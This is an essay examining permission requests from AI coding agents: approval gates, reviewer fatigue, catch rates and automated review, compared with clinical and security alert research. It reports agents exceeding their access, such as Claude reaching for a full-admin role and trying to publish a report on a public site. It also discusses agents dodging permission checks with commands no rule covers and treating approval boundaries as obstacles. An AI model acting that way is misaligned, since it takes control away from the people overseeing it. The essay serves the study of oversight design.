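# Should AI agents pay a cost for asking human permission?

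## What does an agent's request for permission cost?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it edit files, run commands and send messages. Developers often want a person to decide on some of an agent's actions before it takes them. In a permission request, the agent proposes an action and waits for a person, the reviewer, to approve or refuse it. An approval gate is the point at which the software stops the agent until the reviewer answers. Such gates are common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey, lists 15 production systems that have one. Because people's attention is limited, some designs penalize the agent each time it asks. Whether that is a good idea depends first on what a request uses up.

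Suppose a coding agent wants to delete a directory of old build files from a software project. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model can only write the command, and the program around it determines whether the command runs. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program first runs any custom checks the developer has added. It then looks for a rule that forbids the action, then for one that requires a person's confirmation, then checks the session's general mode, and finally looks for a rule that allows the action outright. If none of these settles the matter, the agent stops and the request goes to the reviewer. Anthropic warns developers that this pause can last indefinitely. The reviewer sees the tool's name and the command, and can approve or refuse it. The reviewer can also edit the command before it runs, allow matching commands in future, give a reason for refusing,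 or give the agent something else to do. After a refusal, the agent reads the reason and may try another approach.

Software now answers many of these requests, but those that still reach a person cost as much as before. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that since August 2026, new sessions on the company's Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans start in a mode where a second model checks risky actions. The program falls back on manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

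### What a request uses up

Most obviously, a request for permission takes up the reviewer's time, and more of it than a click does. To answer a request about a directory well, the reviewer has to stop other work and find out what is in the directory and whether anything else depends on it. The prompt may not help much. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and attributes 31 partly to prompts that show a command but not its effect on the files. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises any code in the script.

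Requests also differ in how much effort they take to answer. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure this effort for customer service agents that put questions and confirmations to simulated users. Each question counts as one unit of attention, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if the agent could have done without it. Human annotators then compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. When they saw a difference in effort, they picked the conversation with the higher score as more effortful 75% of the time. A plain count of requests is therefore only a rough guide to the burden on the user.

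Requests also cause delay, because a reviewer who needs only five seconds to answer may not look at the screen for an hour. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a sample of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of these, 720 fell outside the sandbox, the area in which the agent may act freely, and each would have interrupted the user under manual approval. At ten seconds each, the user would spend two hours answering. The waiting could take far longer, and Trębacz and colleagues write that it often makes long background sessions impossible. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use its automated check ship about 25% more proposed code changes. Reduced waiting may not explain all of that difference, since teams that adopt such a feature may differ from the rest in other ways.

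A permission request can also reduce the care a reviewer gives to later ones. Alert fatigue is the decline in attention to alerts that are frequent, repeated or usually unimportant, and approval fatigue is the same decline in people who answer permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes approval fatigue to clicking "approve" many times. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) contrasts a reviewer who gets five requests a day with one who gets five hundred. The second may reach a dangerous request after many routine ones, which draw on the same attention. Turan's results come from a simulation that assumes reviewers tire, so they cannot show that real reviewers do. Other evidence suggests that they do. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on the information in permission prompts when they were short of time, tired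 or overloaded. In an Anthropic experiment, paid testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

That last pair of figures is a catch rate, the share of harmful proposed actions that the reviewer refuses. Companies more often have the approval rate, the share of all requests that reviewers approve. This is harder to interpret because a high rate could mean either that the agent proposes sensible actions or that reviewers aren't reading the requests.

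Unlike the other costs, the loss of care falls on parties outside the request. The agent with the directory gets its answer from a reviewer who is still fresh, but the reviewer is slightly less careful with the next request, whoever sends it. If a harmful action slips through, its victim may have had nothing to do with the directory. Economists call a cost that one party's action puts on others an externality. *The security cost of cheap user interaction* (Böhme and Grossklags, 2011) applied the idea to security software, where every false alarm or needless prompt uses up attention that other programs will need. *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time* (2025) treats attention as a commons, a shared resource that anyone can use and that too many users exhaust. It proposes economists' usual remedy, a Pigouvian tax, which charges for an activity in proportion to the harm it does to others.

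An agent that developers score on one task at a time has no reason to account for this harm. It may ask far too often if asking carries no penalty and lowers its risk of error even slightly. But waiting for an answer slows the agent's task, so an agent under pressure to finish could ask too rarely even without a penalty.

### What the designer charges

The cost of a request is the reviewer's time, the delay, and the reduced care taken over later requests. The charge is the penalty the designer gives the agent for asking, and it need not match the cost. A charge of one unit per request is the same whether the reviewer glances at the request for five seconds or investigates it for half an hour. It also stays the same from the first request of the morning to the fiftieth, when the reviewer's remaining care may be much more valuable.

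A charge for asking can be a deduction from the model's reward in training. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) trained a model on tasks with missing or contradictory instructions. The reward was based on a score that combined the share of the model's questions that were relevant with the share of the problems in the instructions that its questions resolved. An irrelevant question lowers the first share, so it tends to reduce the model's reward. The charge changes the model's habits during training, so no deduction is needed once the model is in use.

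Where a planning program compares the expected results of several actions, the charge can be a term in its objective. Zhang and colleagues write the value of a session as

U = R − λA

where R is the score for the task, between 0 and 1, A is the total attention cost in the units described above, and λ is how much of the score a user would give up to save one unit. They use this formula to evaluate agents, but a planner could maximise it directly. At their illustrative λ of 0.03, a question that costs two units has to raise the expected score by more than six points out of a hundred to be worth asking.

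A request budget is a fixed number of requests that an agent may make in a task or period, and each request then costs one unit of it. The real loss is the later request that the agent can no longer make. (A rate limit, which caps how fast requests may arrive, works on similar lines but only makes the agent wait.)

The charge can also be money, billed to the deployer, the person or company that runs the agent. No coding tool described here bills for a human reviewer's attention, but some have charged for the automated review that replaces it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* notes that automatic review can add to a customer's usage, and Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code subscribers for the equivalent in August 2026. Such charges affect the agent only indirectly, when the deployer responds by changing the agent's settings or instructions.

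Run-time penalties on language models are generally indirect in this way. A deployed model's weights are normally fixed, and its output depends on those weights and the text it is given. Subtracting 0.1 from a score after every request therefore doesn't change the model's behavior unless the developer trained the model with that deduction, tells the model about it, or has the software stop the agent when the deductions reach a limit. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) includes a question-answering example in which the prompt tells the model that each step reduces the value of a correct answer, so looking up a document before answering lowers the possible reward.

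Enforcing a limit on an agent's questions seems to work better than telling it to ask sparingly. On a scale from 0 to 100, the customer-service agents that Zhang and colleagues tested had an average attention cost of 29.5 when they could ask freely. An instruction to ask sparingly lowered the average to 24.9. When the prompt set a budget of one to three questions and the software refused any more, the average fell to 13.7. However, the instruction didn't state a charge for asking, and one that did might have worked better.

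Charges also differ in whether the agent can get them back. Asking is free if the agent loses nothing by it. Under a flat charge, the agent with the directory loses the same amount whether the reviewer says yes or no. Under a refunded charge, it gets the amount back if a stated condition holds, such as the reviewer approving the request. The designer could instead refund the charge when the reviewer refuses, on the view that a refusal shows the request was needed, or when the reviewer marks the question as worth asking.

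It also matters whether a request is mandatory, meaning that a rule compels it, or discretionary, meaning that the agent chooses to make it. In Claude Code, a user can write a rule that sends every matching command to a person, and Anthropic states that the rule holds even in the mode that skips most permission checks. No rule can pre-approve removing what the program recognises as a critical path, such as the user's home directory; the program asks or refuses, depending on the mode. Codex always requires approval for calls to connected apps that advertise themselves as destructive. Under OpenAI's `on-request` setting, the agent works inside its sandbox and asks when it needs to go beyond it, which leaves it some choice, since it can often look for a way to stay inside.

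Zhang and colleagues exempt mandatory exchanges from the budget and charge for the rest. The classifier that separates the two agreed with human labels 91% of the time, about as often as two human annotators agreed with each other, so the distinction is workable but not sharp. Exempting mandatory requests seems sensible, because an agent can't skip a question that the software asks on its behalf. A charge can still change what the agent does. An agent charged for every deletion prompt might leave the old directory alone, or it might empty the directory with a command that no rule covers. *Let the Agent Do It?* observes that agents already look for other ways to proceed after a refusal.

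### Permission requests and clarifying questions

Much of the experimental evidence on penalizing agents for asking comes from clarifying questions, where the agent asks for missing information rather than permission to act. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that needs to know which database to use for a new project. In Claude Code, such a question goes through the same channel as a request to delete files and pauses the agent in the same way. We should therefore be able to learn something about the reviewer time and delay that permission requests involve from findings about clarifying questions.

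They carry over less well to the agent's motives. Each task that Trinh and colleagues built contains several gaps that only a person can fill, and the reference models passed at most 5% of the time when they could not ask. A good question therefore helps the agent earn its own reward, and the agent can weigh a charge for asking against that benefit. A permission request, by contrast, guards against the agent's own errors and aims. The agent may already know what it wants to do, and the best result for everyone else may be a refusal, which leaves its task unfinished. Trębacz and colleagues make a related point about Codex, that training to complete the user's task creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. If the agent's score doesn't count the harm that a refusal prevents, even a small charge could outweigh everything the agent would gain by asking.

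Agents can overstep for reasons that have little to do with missing information, as some cases from inside Anthropic show. Asked to set up read-only access to billing, Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. In another session, after an upload to an internal drive failed, it tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The automated check stopped both attempts. An agent that sees nothing unclear in its instructions won't ask a clarifying question at such a moment, however easy it is to ask.

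Measures of a good question also differ. Zhang and colleagues count a question as largely avoidable when an agent asks a customer to confirm the only order on the account. It is avoidable as a request for information, because the agent can look the order up, but it might be worth the interruption as a check on what the agent is about to do with the order.

### Too many requests, or none where one was due

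An agent can fail by asking for permission so often that its reviewers stop reviewing. Some users go further and remove the approval step. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that users had let the agent run without prompts in 80 of its 290 reports, some because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had approved in advance every command beginning with `python`. They also found one configuration file that always allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself with no approvals and no sandbox.

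Agents can also fail to ask when they should. On database tasks, Trinh and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex, a model from early 2026, asked about only 14% of the gaps in its instructions and guessed at the rest. This can happen even when every permission rule works as written. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, participants' agents did more than they were asked to do without crossing any boundary that would have triggered a prompt. Charging agents for requests would discourage excessive asking, but it would also push them towards staying silent when they should ask. That failure is much harder to notice, because a log records only the requests an agent made. The user may find out about a missing one only after coming across the results of what the agent did.

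## How do frequent alerts affect doctors, nurses and security analysts?

Hospitals and corporate security teams used alerts long before AI agents began asking for permission, and researchers have studied how people respond to them for about twenty years. The best-studied case is the drug-safety alert. When a doctor enters a prescription, the hospital's software checks the drug against the patient's records, such as other prescriptions and allergies, and shows an alert if it finds a conflict. The doctor can accept the alert and change the order, or override it and prescribe the drug anyway.

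Doctors override most alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Newer reviews of drug interaction alerts found similar rates. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated an average override rate of 79.8%, with single studies ranging from 55% to 96%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 studies and estimated an average of 90%. Its I², the share of variation between studies that goes beyond chance, was 100%, so the average may not describe any particular hospital well.

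Nurses have a similar problem with alarms from patient monitors. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies of alerts from wearable sensors. The effects were mainly negative in 30, positive in 14 and mixed in four. Staff ignored alarms, including some that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and on some wards they switched alarms off because alarm fatigue had become unsustainable.

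### An override is not always a mistake

A doctor may override a drug interaction alert because they know the patient has taken both drugs together for years without trouble. "Patient tolerated before" and "will monitor" are among the most common reasons doctors give for overrides. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) collected 23 studies. In many of them, pharmacists or physicians reviewed patients' charts to judge whether the overrides were appropriate, and the answer depended heavily on the type of alert.

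| Type of alert | Share that doctors overrode | Share of overrides that raters judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of drug interaction overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. If doctors overrode 800 of 1,000 alerts, that would mean anywhere from about 26 mistakes to more than 720, so the override rate alone is almost useless for judging safety. Some of the variation is probably because each research team wrote its own criteria, though raters within a study agreed closely with each other. Only five of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review looked at whether inappropriate overrides harmed patients, and all five reported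 more adverse drug effects.

Clinicians' overrides can follow a sensible pattern, as they did with genetic alerts warning that a patient's body breaks down common painkillers slowly. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that clinicians accepted 63% of 2,361 such alerts. They accepted only 40% when the patient had already taken a drug of this kind, and the study's counts imply that they accepted about 96% for everyone else. Whether or not the overrides were medically right, these clinicians were clearly responding to something about the patient and not just dismissing alerts automatically.

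Researchers still tend to treat the override rate as a measure of fatigue. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a measurable definition of alert fatigue, which used the number of alerts as a proxy. They suggest measuring a lasting fall in appropriate responses from a known baseline instead. As a rough check, they also suggest comparing override rates across types of alert. If doctors override every type at a similarly high rate, fatigue is a plausible explanation. If they override one type far more than another, the cause may be that alert's design or how doctors judge its importance.

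Asking people whether alerts fatigue them can give misleading results. One participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* had stopped expecting the hospital's alerts to be useful and said, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved". That person would report little fatigue on a questionnaire but could still miss a serious warning.

### Alarms in security operations

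Analysts in a security operations centre watch an organisation's network for attacks. Software raises an alarm when activity matches a rule, and an analyst decides whether the alarm is real. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who do this work and interviewed 21. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate, not a measured rate. It includes many alarms that the paper calls benign triggers, in which the software correctly detects activity that turns out to be legitimate. For example, one security firm's customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to destroy data. The firm couldn't turn the rule off without missing real attacks.

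In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million alerts that one network monitor at a US supercomputing centre produced between 2018 and 2022. The centre's security team of nine received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, although software handled some of them automatically from 2020. Benign triggers accounted for 49% of the alerts, and at least 27% came from failed attacks. About 0.01% were connected to a successful attack. The network alerts contained nothing that would have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks in that period. The centre's research network was unusually open, so the proportions will differ elsewhere.

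The pharmaceutical reviewers in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* found that most of the drug alerts they checked were correct in content, but many were irrelevant to the patient.

Alahmadi and colleagues' interviews suggest that so many of these alarms reach a person because whoever raises an alarm rarely has to do the work of checking it. Companies that sell detection tools compete on how many threats they catch. Some rules are loose because the people who write them want to cover every variant of an attack. At outside firms that monitor other companies' networks, analysts pass doubtful alarms on to the customer, partly to avoid looking incompetent if one turns out to be real. The argument about externalities would predict this overuse of other people's attention, since the sender gives up nothing to get it. But none of these organisations charged for alarms,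 so the interviews don't show whether a charge would have removed the useless ones or the doubtful ones that were worth checking.

Not everyone agrees that false alarms are the main problem. Security staff interviewed for an earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues, cited by Alahmadi and colleagues, didn't consider them a significant issue. The disagreement is probably partly about definitions, since an analyst may not count a benign trigger as a false alarm. Vendors' surveys do little to settle it. In *Anton's Alert Fatigue*, Chuvakin lists several of their figures, including a claim that teams ignore 62% of alerts, and calls much of the data conflicting and useless.

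There is less research on how good the analysts' decisions are. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, cite a survey by Tariq and colleagues (2025) for the view that large numbers of false alarms tire analysts and make them less efficient. They also ran a test at a European security centre, where 12 full-time analysts judged six cases built from the centre's real alarms. The analysts correctly separated true alarms from false ones 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. Random guessing would get about half of the true-or-false decisions right, so the explanations may better indicate how these analysts would handle an unfamiliar alarm. Neither expertise nor confidence predicted which analysts would explain the alarms correctly.

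### Workload

People use "alert fatigue" for at least three different problems. The reader may have too much else to deal with when an alert arrives, may no longer take it in because it looks so familiar, or may have learned, often correctly, that alerts of that kind are almost never important. All three problems lower the response rate, so researchers easily confuse them.

Ancker and colleagues tried to separate some of the possible reasons clinicians ignore alerts. They used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, covering about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. Clinicians with more patients or more visits did not accept fewer alerts, which suggests that workload alone was not the problem. But with each additional reminder per visit, the likelihood of accepting any one of them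 fell by 30%.

That drop may not be due to fatigue at all. The typical clinician got about three reminders a visit. Suppose a clinician who gets three accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. A clinician who gets four and has a 30% lower acceptance rate accepts 14%, or 0.56 per visit. The amount of recommended care hardly changes, as would happen if each visit had room for only a certain amount of it. Ancker and colleagues adjusted for how many illnesses patients had, but they compared different clinicians rather than changing anyone's reminders, so the clinicians or their patients may have differed in other ways.

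Ancker and colleagues also describe a randomised trial of public health messages sent by email, fax or text. Recipients' odds of remembering the content fell by 41% with each additional message per week. In a study of alerts about warfarin, a blood thinner, the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of less important alerts on the screen at the same time. However, in their 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. The hospitals differed in so many other ways that this comparison could easily miss an effect.

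The evidence that a busy day reduces care is weak, but the evidence that showing several alerts at once does so is fairly good. The obvious remedy is to show fewer at a time, and better timing could also help. The reminders in New York generally appeared when the clinician opened the patient's chart, and doctors in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue* said they quickly dismissed such alerts because they had opened the chart to do something else.

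### Habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they encounter repeatedly. If habituation explains alert fatigue, people should respond well to a new alert and then gradually stop responding. One randomised study that Ancker and colleagues cite found this pattern with alerts asking doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial. The response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

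Ancker and colleagues didn't find habituation in their own data. Of the six new reminders they followed over time, only one, for flu vaccination, showed an early peak followed by a decline, and late in the flu season many patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere. Clinicians didn't tire of the genetic painkiller alerts either, accepting 60% in 2020, 66% in 2022 and 60% in 2024, with no significant difference between years. Six reminders and one kind of genetic alert aren't enough to rule habituation out, but it doesn't seem to happen automatically. The painkiller alerts were also limited to patients with a relevant gene variant, so clinicians had less reason to learn to ignore them.

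About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts in New York were repeats that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. When the proportion of repeated reminders rose by five percentage points, acceptance fell by 10%. This may be habituation, but a simpler explanation is that clinicians were sticking to their earlier decisions. A doctor who had a good reason to override an alert in March probably still has it in September. When clinicians overrode the first of a series of reminders, they overrode later ones 88% of the time, compared with 52% when they had accepted the first.

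If people stop noticing an alert because it always looks the same, designers could change its appearance or turn it off for a while. That won't help a doctor who has already read and answered the alert. The software should instead save the answer and reuse it, much as Claude Code lets a user allow matching commands in future. But a saved answer can become unsafe if circumstances change, for instance if the patient's kidneys have since failed.

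### A low share of alerts that matter

When attacks are rare, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this point about security software using Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) / [P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm | no attack) × P(no attack)]

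The left-hand side is the share of alarms that are real. Suppose 10 actions in 10,000 are harmful, and a detector flags 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. It will raise 9 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so about 8% of its alarms are real. Catching every harmful action would add only one true alarm. Halving the false alarm rate instead would raise the share of real alarms to about 15%. This is why Axelsson calls the false alarm rate the limiting factor.

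People adjust how often they respond to an alarm depending on how reliable it is. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) summarises experiments in which operators were told that an alarm was correct 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and responded to roughly that share of alarms. This behaviour, called probability matching, can be a reasonable way to save effort, but someone who responds to a quarter of the alarms without knowing which are real will catch only about a quarter of the real ones. Operators who had no way to check the alarms tended to obey all of them or ignore all of them.

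When threats make up a small share of what people check, people can also become worse at recognising a threat they are looking straight at. In visual search, where someone scans an image for a target such as a weapon in a suitcase, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. Something similar seems to happen with phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or money. Layman and Roden describe a study by Sawyer and Hancock in which people became worse at detecting malicious emails as they became rarer.

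Layman and Roden tested how false alarms affect security analysis with volunteers at a US university, and analysed the results from 51 of them. Each participant saw 50 simulated alarms about one account logging in from two distant cities, and decided which to pass to a senior analyst. In one group half of the alarms were false, and in the other 86% were. The group with more false alarms took longer over each alarm, 21.4 seconds against 15.6. Typically, 33% of the alarms that a participant in this group passed on were real, compared with 80% in the other group.

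But the second group didn't miss significantly more attacks. The median participant caught 83% of the true alarms in the group with fewer false ones and 86% in the group with more. The average was lower in the second group, however, at 69% compared with 78%. With so few people, and only seven true alarms each in the second group, the experiment could have missed a real decline. Layman and Roden also note that Sawyer and Hancock saw their effect only when 99% of the emails were harmless. So the damage may begin only when the share of true alarms is much lower than the 14% in this experiment. That would still include most real security centres and probably most queues of permission requests.

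Training also affects how well people judge alerts. In an experiment by Dutt and colleagues that Layman and Roden describe, some participants trained on a set of alarms in which 52% were real threats and others on a set with 12%. Both groups then judged a set with 32%. The group that had trained with the higher share caught more threats and mistook fewer false alarms for threats. Practice with a higher share of real threats might therefore help reviewers even if nobody can change the share they see at work.

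When only a small share of alerts are important, the remedy is to remove the unimportant ones. This is harder than just reducing the number of alerts, because someone has to know which ones are unimportant. Suppose 10 alerts in a queue of 1,000 are important. Deleting half the queue at random halves the workload, but it also loses about five important alerts and leaves the share at about 1%. Deleting 900 unimportant alerts raises the share to 10% and loses no important ones.

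### What happened when hospitals showed fewer alerts

Cutting alerts usually lowers the override rate, but it doesn't always make staff handle alerts more carefully. Ancker and colleagues cite a before-and-after study in which a hospital retired irrelevant drug interaction alerts and its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. If the pharmacists had been getting 1,000 alerts and overriding 930, and the hospital removed 500 that they always overrode, they would then override 430 of the remaining 500, or 86%, without treating any alert differently. The pharmacists did save time, but the lower rate doesn't show that they became more careful. In other hospitals the rate barely changed. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts* found that it was still high even where hospitals had cut the number of alerts substantially.

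A better test is whether patients get fewer dangerous drug combinations. *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of 9,887 patients in nine Dutch intensive care units. The units switched at different times, in random order, to software that showed interaction alerts only for combinations that posed a high risk in intensive care. Patients received 35.6 high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations before the switch and 26.2 after it. After adjusting for differences between units and patients, the researchers found a 12% reduction (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%).

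This is the strongest evidence here that showing people fewer, better-chosen alerts can improve safety. However, only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before the trial, so the new software gave the other four more alerts than before. The 12% therefore combines the benefit of removing unhelpful alerts with that of introducing helpful ones. The trial's main measure was also how often patients received risky combinations, not how often the drugs harmed them. Of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, only five examined clinical outcomes.

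Hospitals can also keep the alerts and make only the serious ones hard to dismiss. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital that sorted its prescription alerts into three levels. Mandatory alerts stopped the problem prescription 97% of the time, warnings 54% and reminders 1%. The hospital assigned more serious problems to higher levels, so the difference reflects both how serious the problem was and how hard the alert was to dismiss. Doctors saw more than 52,000 reminders and changed the prescription after about 500 of them. The hospital could have dropped nearly all the reminders with very little loss if it knew that those 500 changes weren't important.

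Security teams write exceptions into their rules to silence known false alarms. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that these exceptions accumulate and persist. An exception that made sense when an analyst added it can keep hiding alarms after the network has changed.

### From alerts to permission requests

A doctor can ignore a reminder and continue the visit, and network traffic continues when an analyst ignores the alarm it set off, but an AI agent stops if a reviewer ignores its permission request. This seems safer, because neglect causes a delay instead of a harmful action. However, a tired reviewer can't just ignore a request if someone is waiting for the work, and the quickest way to clear it and restart the task is to approve it. Fatigue that makes security analysts ignore alarms would therefore make reviewers in a coding tool approve requests, and the log would record each approval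 as a human decision.

Drug alerts and permission requests also differ in who made the plan. With a drug alert, the doctor has made the plan and the software flags a problem. The doctor has often examined the patient, which is why so many overrides turn out to be right. With a permission request, the agent has made the plan, and the reviewer may have less information about it than the agent. A reviewer who approves a request without much thought is therefore relying on less knowledge than a doctor who overrides an alert without much thought. High override rates may reflect sound decisions, but that explanation is harder to apply to high approval rates unless the agent is very reliable.

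The security experiment's reassuring result may not carry over to people reviewing an agent's requests either. Layman and Roden's volunteers kept catching attacks despite all the false alarms partly because they could pass anything doubtful to a senior analyst without penalty. One wrote that they escalated many more alarms than seemed necessary to avoid missing a threat. For someone reviewing an agent's requests, the cautious choice is to refuse, which delays the work immediately and may annoy the person who wanted it done. Reviewers under that pressure might well lose sensitivity, even though the volunteers didn't.

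What should carry over is the effect of a low share, since it depends on the mix of cases and not on what happens when nobody answers. It may even get worse as agents improve. An agent that proposes a harmful action once in 20 requests gives its reviewer regular practice at spotting one, while an agent that does so once in 2,000 gives almost none. (The testers in Anthropic's experiment, who caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, could have been tired, habituated or both.)

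Penalizing an agent for asking permission would shorten the reviewer's queue, which should help when requests compete for attention. Whether it also raises the share of requests that deserve attention depends on which requests the agent stops making. That share rises if the agent stops asking about routine file edits, but if it stops asking when it expects a refusal, the reviewer sees even fewer of the actions that should be stopped.

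## How carefully do people review requests from AI agents?

Before making automated review the default in Claude Code in August 2026, Anthropic tested how well people review commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran in either case.

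The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, a catch rate of 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved and missed six that they refused. On these figures, having a person review whatever the check let through would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

Testers also refused dangerous commands less often later in a session, rejecting about 17% of those that appeared early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw just one dangerous command, so these rates compare different people, not the same people as they tire. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been faster clickers to begin with, and Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when to show the command.

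The 17% catch rate matters more than the decline when deciding whether to charge agents for asking. Even if fatigue caused the whole decline and a charge kept every session short, reviewers would go from catching one dangerous command in 20 to one in six, and would still approve the rest.

### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic was evaluating its own product and wanted to make it the default. A gap of 75 percentage points is too large to blame entirely on a favourable choice of commands, but "clearly dangerous" commands are probably the easiest for an automated check to catch. In an earlier Anthropic test, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The company wrote then that switching to the check was "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. Some of the 52 cases were in the test because an employee had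 refused the action, so some people do read the prompts.

The testers also had nothing to lose, because approving a command that wipes a throwaway environment does no harm. A tester who approved one knowing this wasn't necessarily careless. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 82% of surveyed practitioners said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. However, people often take more care than usual when they know they're being evaluated. Developers protecting their own code would probably catch more than 13.6%, but Anthropic didn't plant commands in real projects, so we don't know how much more.

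### What approval rates show

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% reported in Anthropic's earlier post. Anthropic argues that a rate this high suggests many users are approving by reflex, but the rate would also be this high if nearly all the requests were safe. A reviewer who approves 97 of 100 requests may have refused the only 3 that deserved refusal, or may have caught only 3 of 20.

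To tell whether people review requests carefully or approve them by reflex, an experimenter can plant a request they know is dangerous. A careful reviewer will refuse it even if such requests are rare, while someone clicking by reflex will approve it.

If real users caught dangerous requests at the testers' rate of 13.6% and refused no others, about 22% of Claude Code's requests would have to be dangerous for users to refuse 3% of all requests. That is very hard to believe of a tool that people use all day. So it seems likely that most requests are safe, that reviewers would miss many of the dangerous ones, and that most refusals have little to do with danger. For example, a user might refuse a harmless command because it seems unnecessary.

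People's settings are better evidence that they have stopped reviewing requests. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow programs, such as Python, that can run almost anything. About 62% had ever turned prompts off or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts bypassed. Those sessions produce almost no prompts, so the 97% figure mostly covers people who still get asked.

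People who turn off permission prompts may still supervise the agent. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an Anthropic usage study found that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give Claude more freedom. Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's report. These users seem to be watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. Interrupting can correct a badly chosen approach, but it helps less when a command deletes files in under a second.

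Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that were manually approved with ones that used the automated check. All of them had been flagged by its safety systems and came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session. Claude took a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

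This result fits with the experiment but adds little to it. The comparison is observational, and because users chose which mode to work in, the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems, so if users follow that advice, manual sessions offer more chances to damage those systems. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If automated sessions were flagged more often for minor matters, serious harm would make up a smaller share of their flagged sessions even if it was just as common.

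### Experiments outside Anthropic

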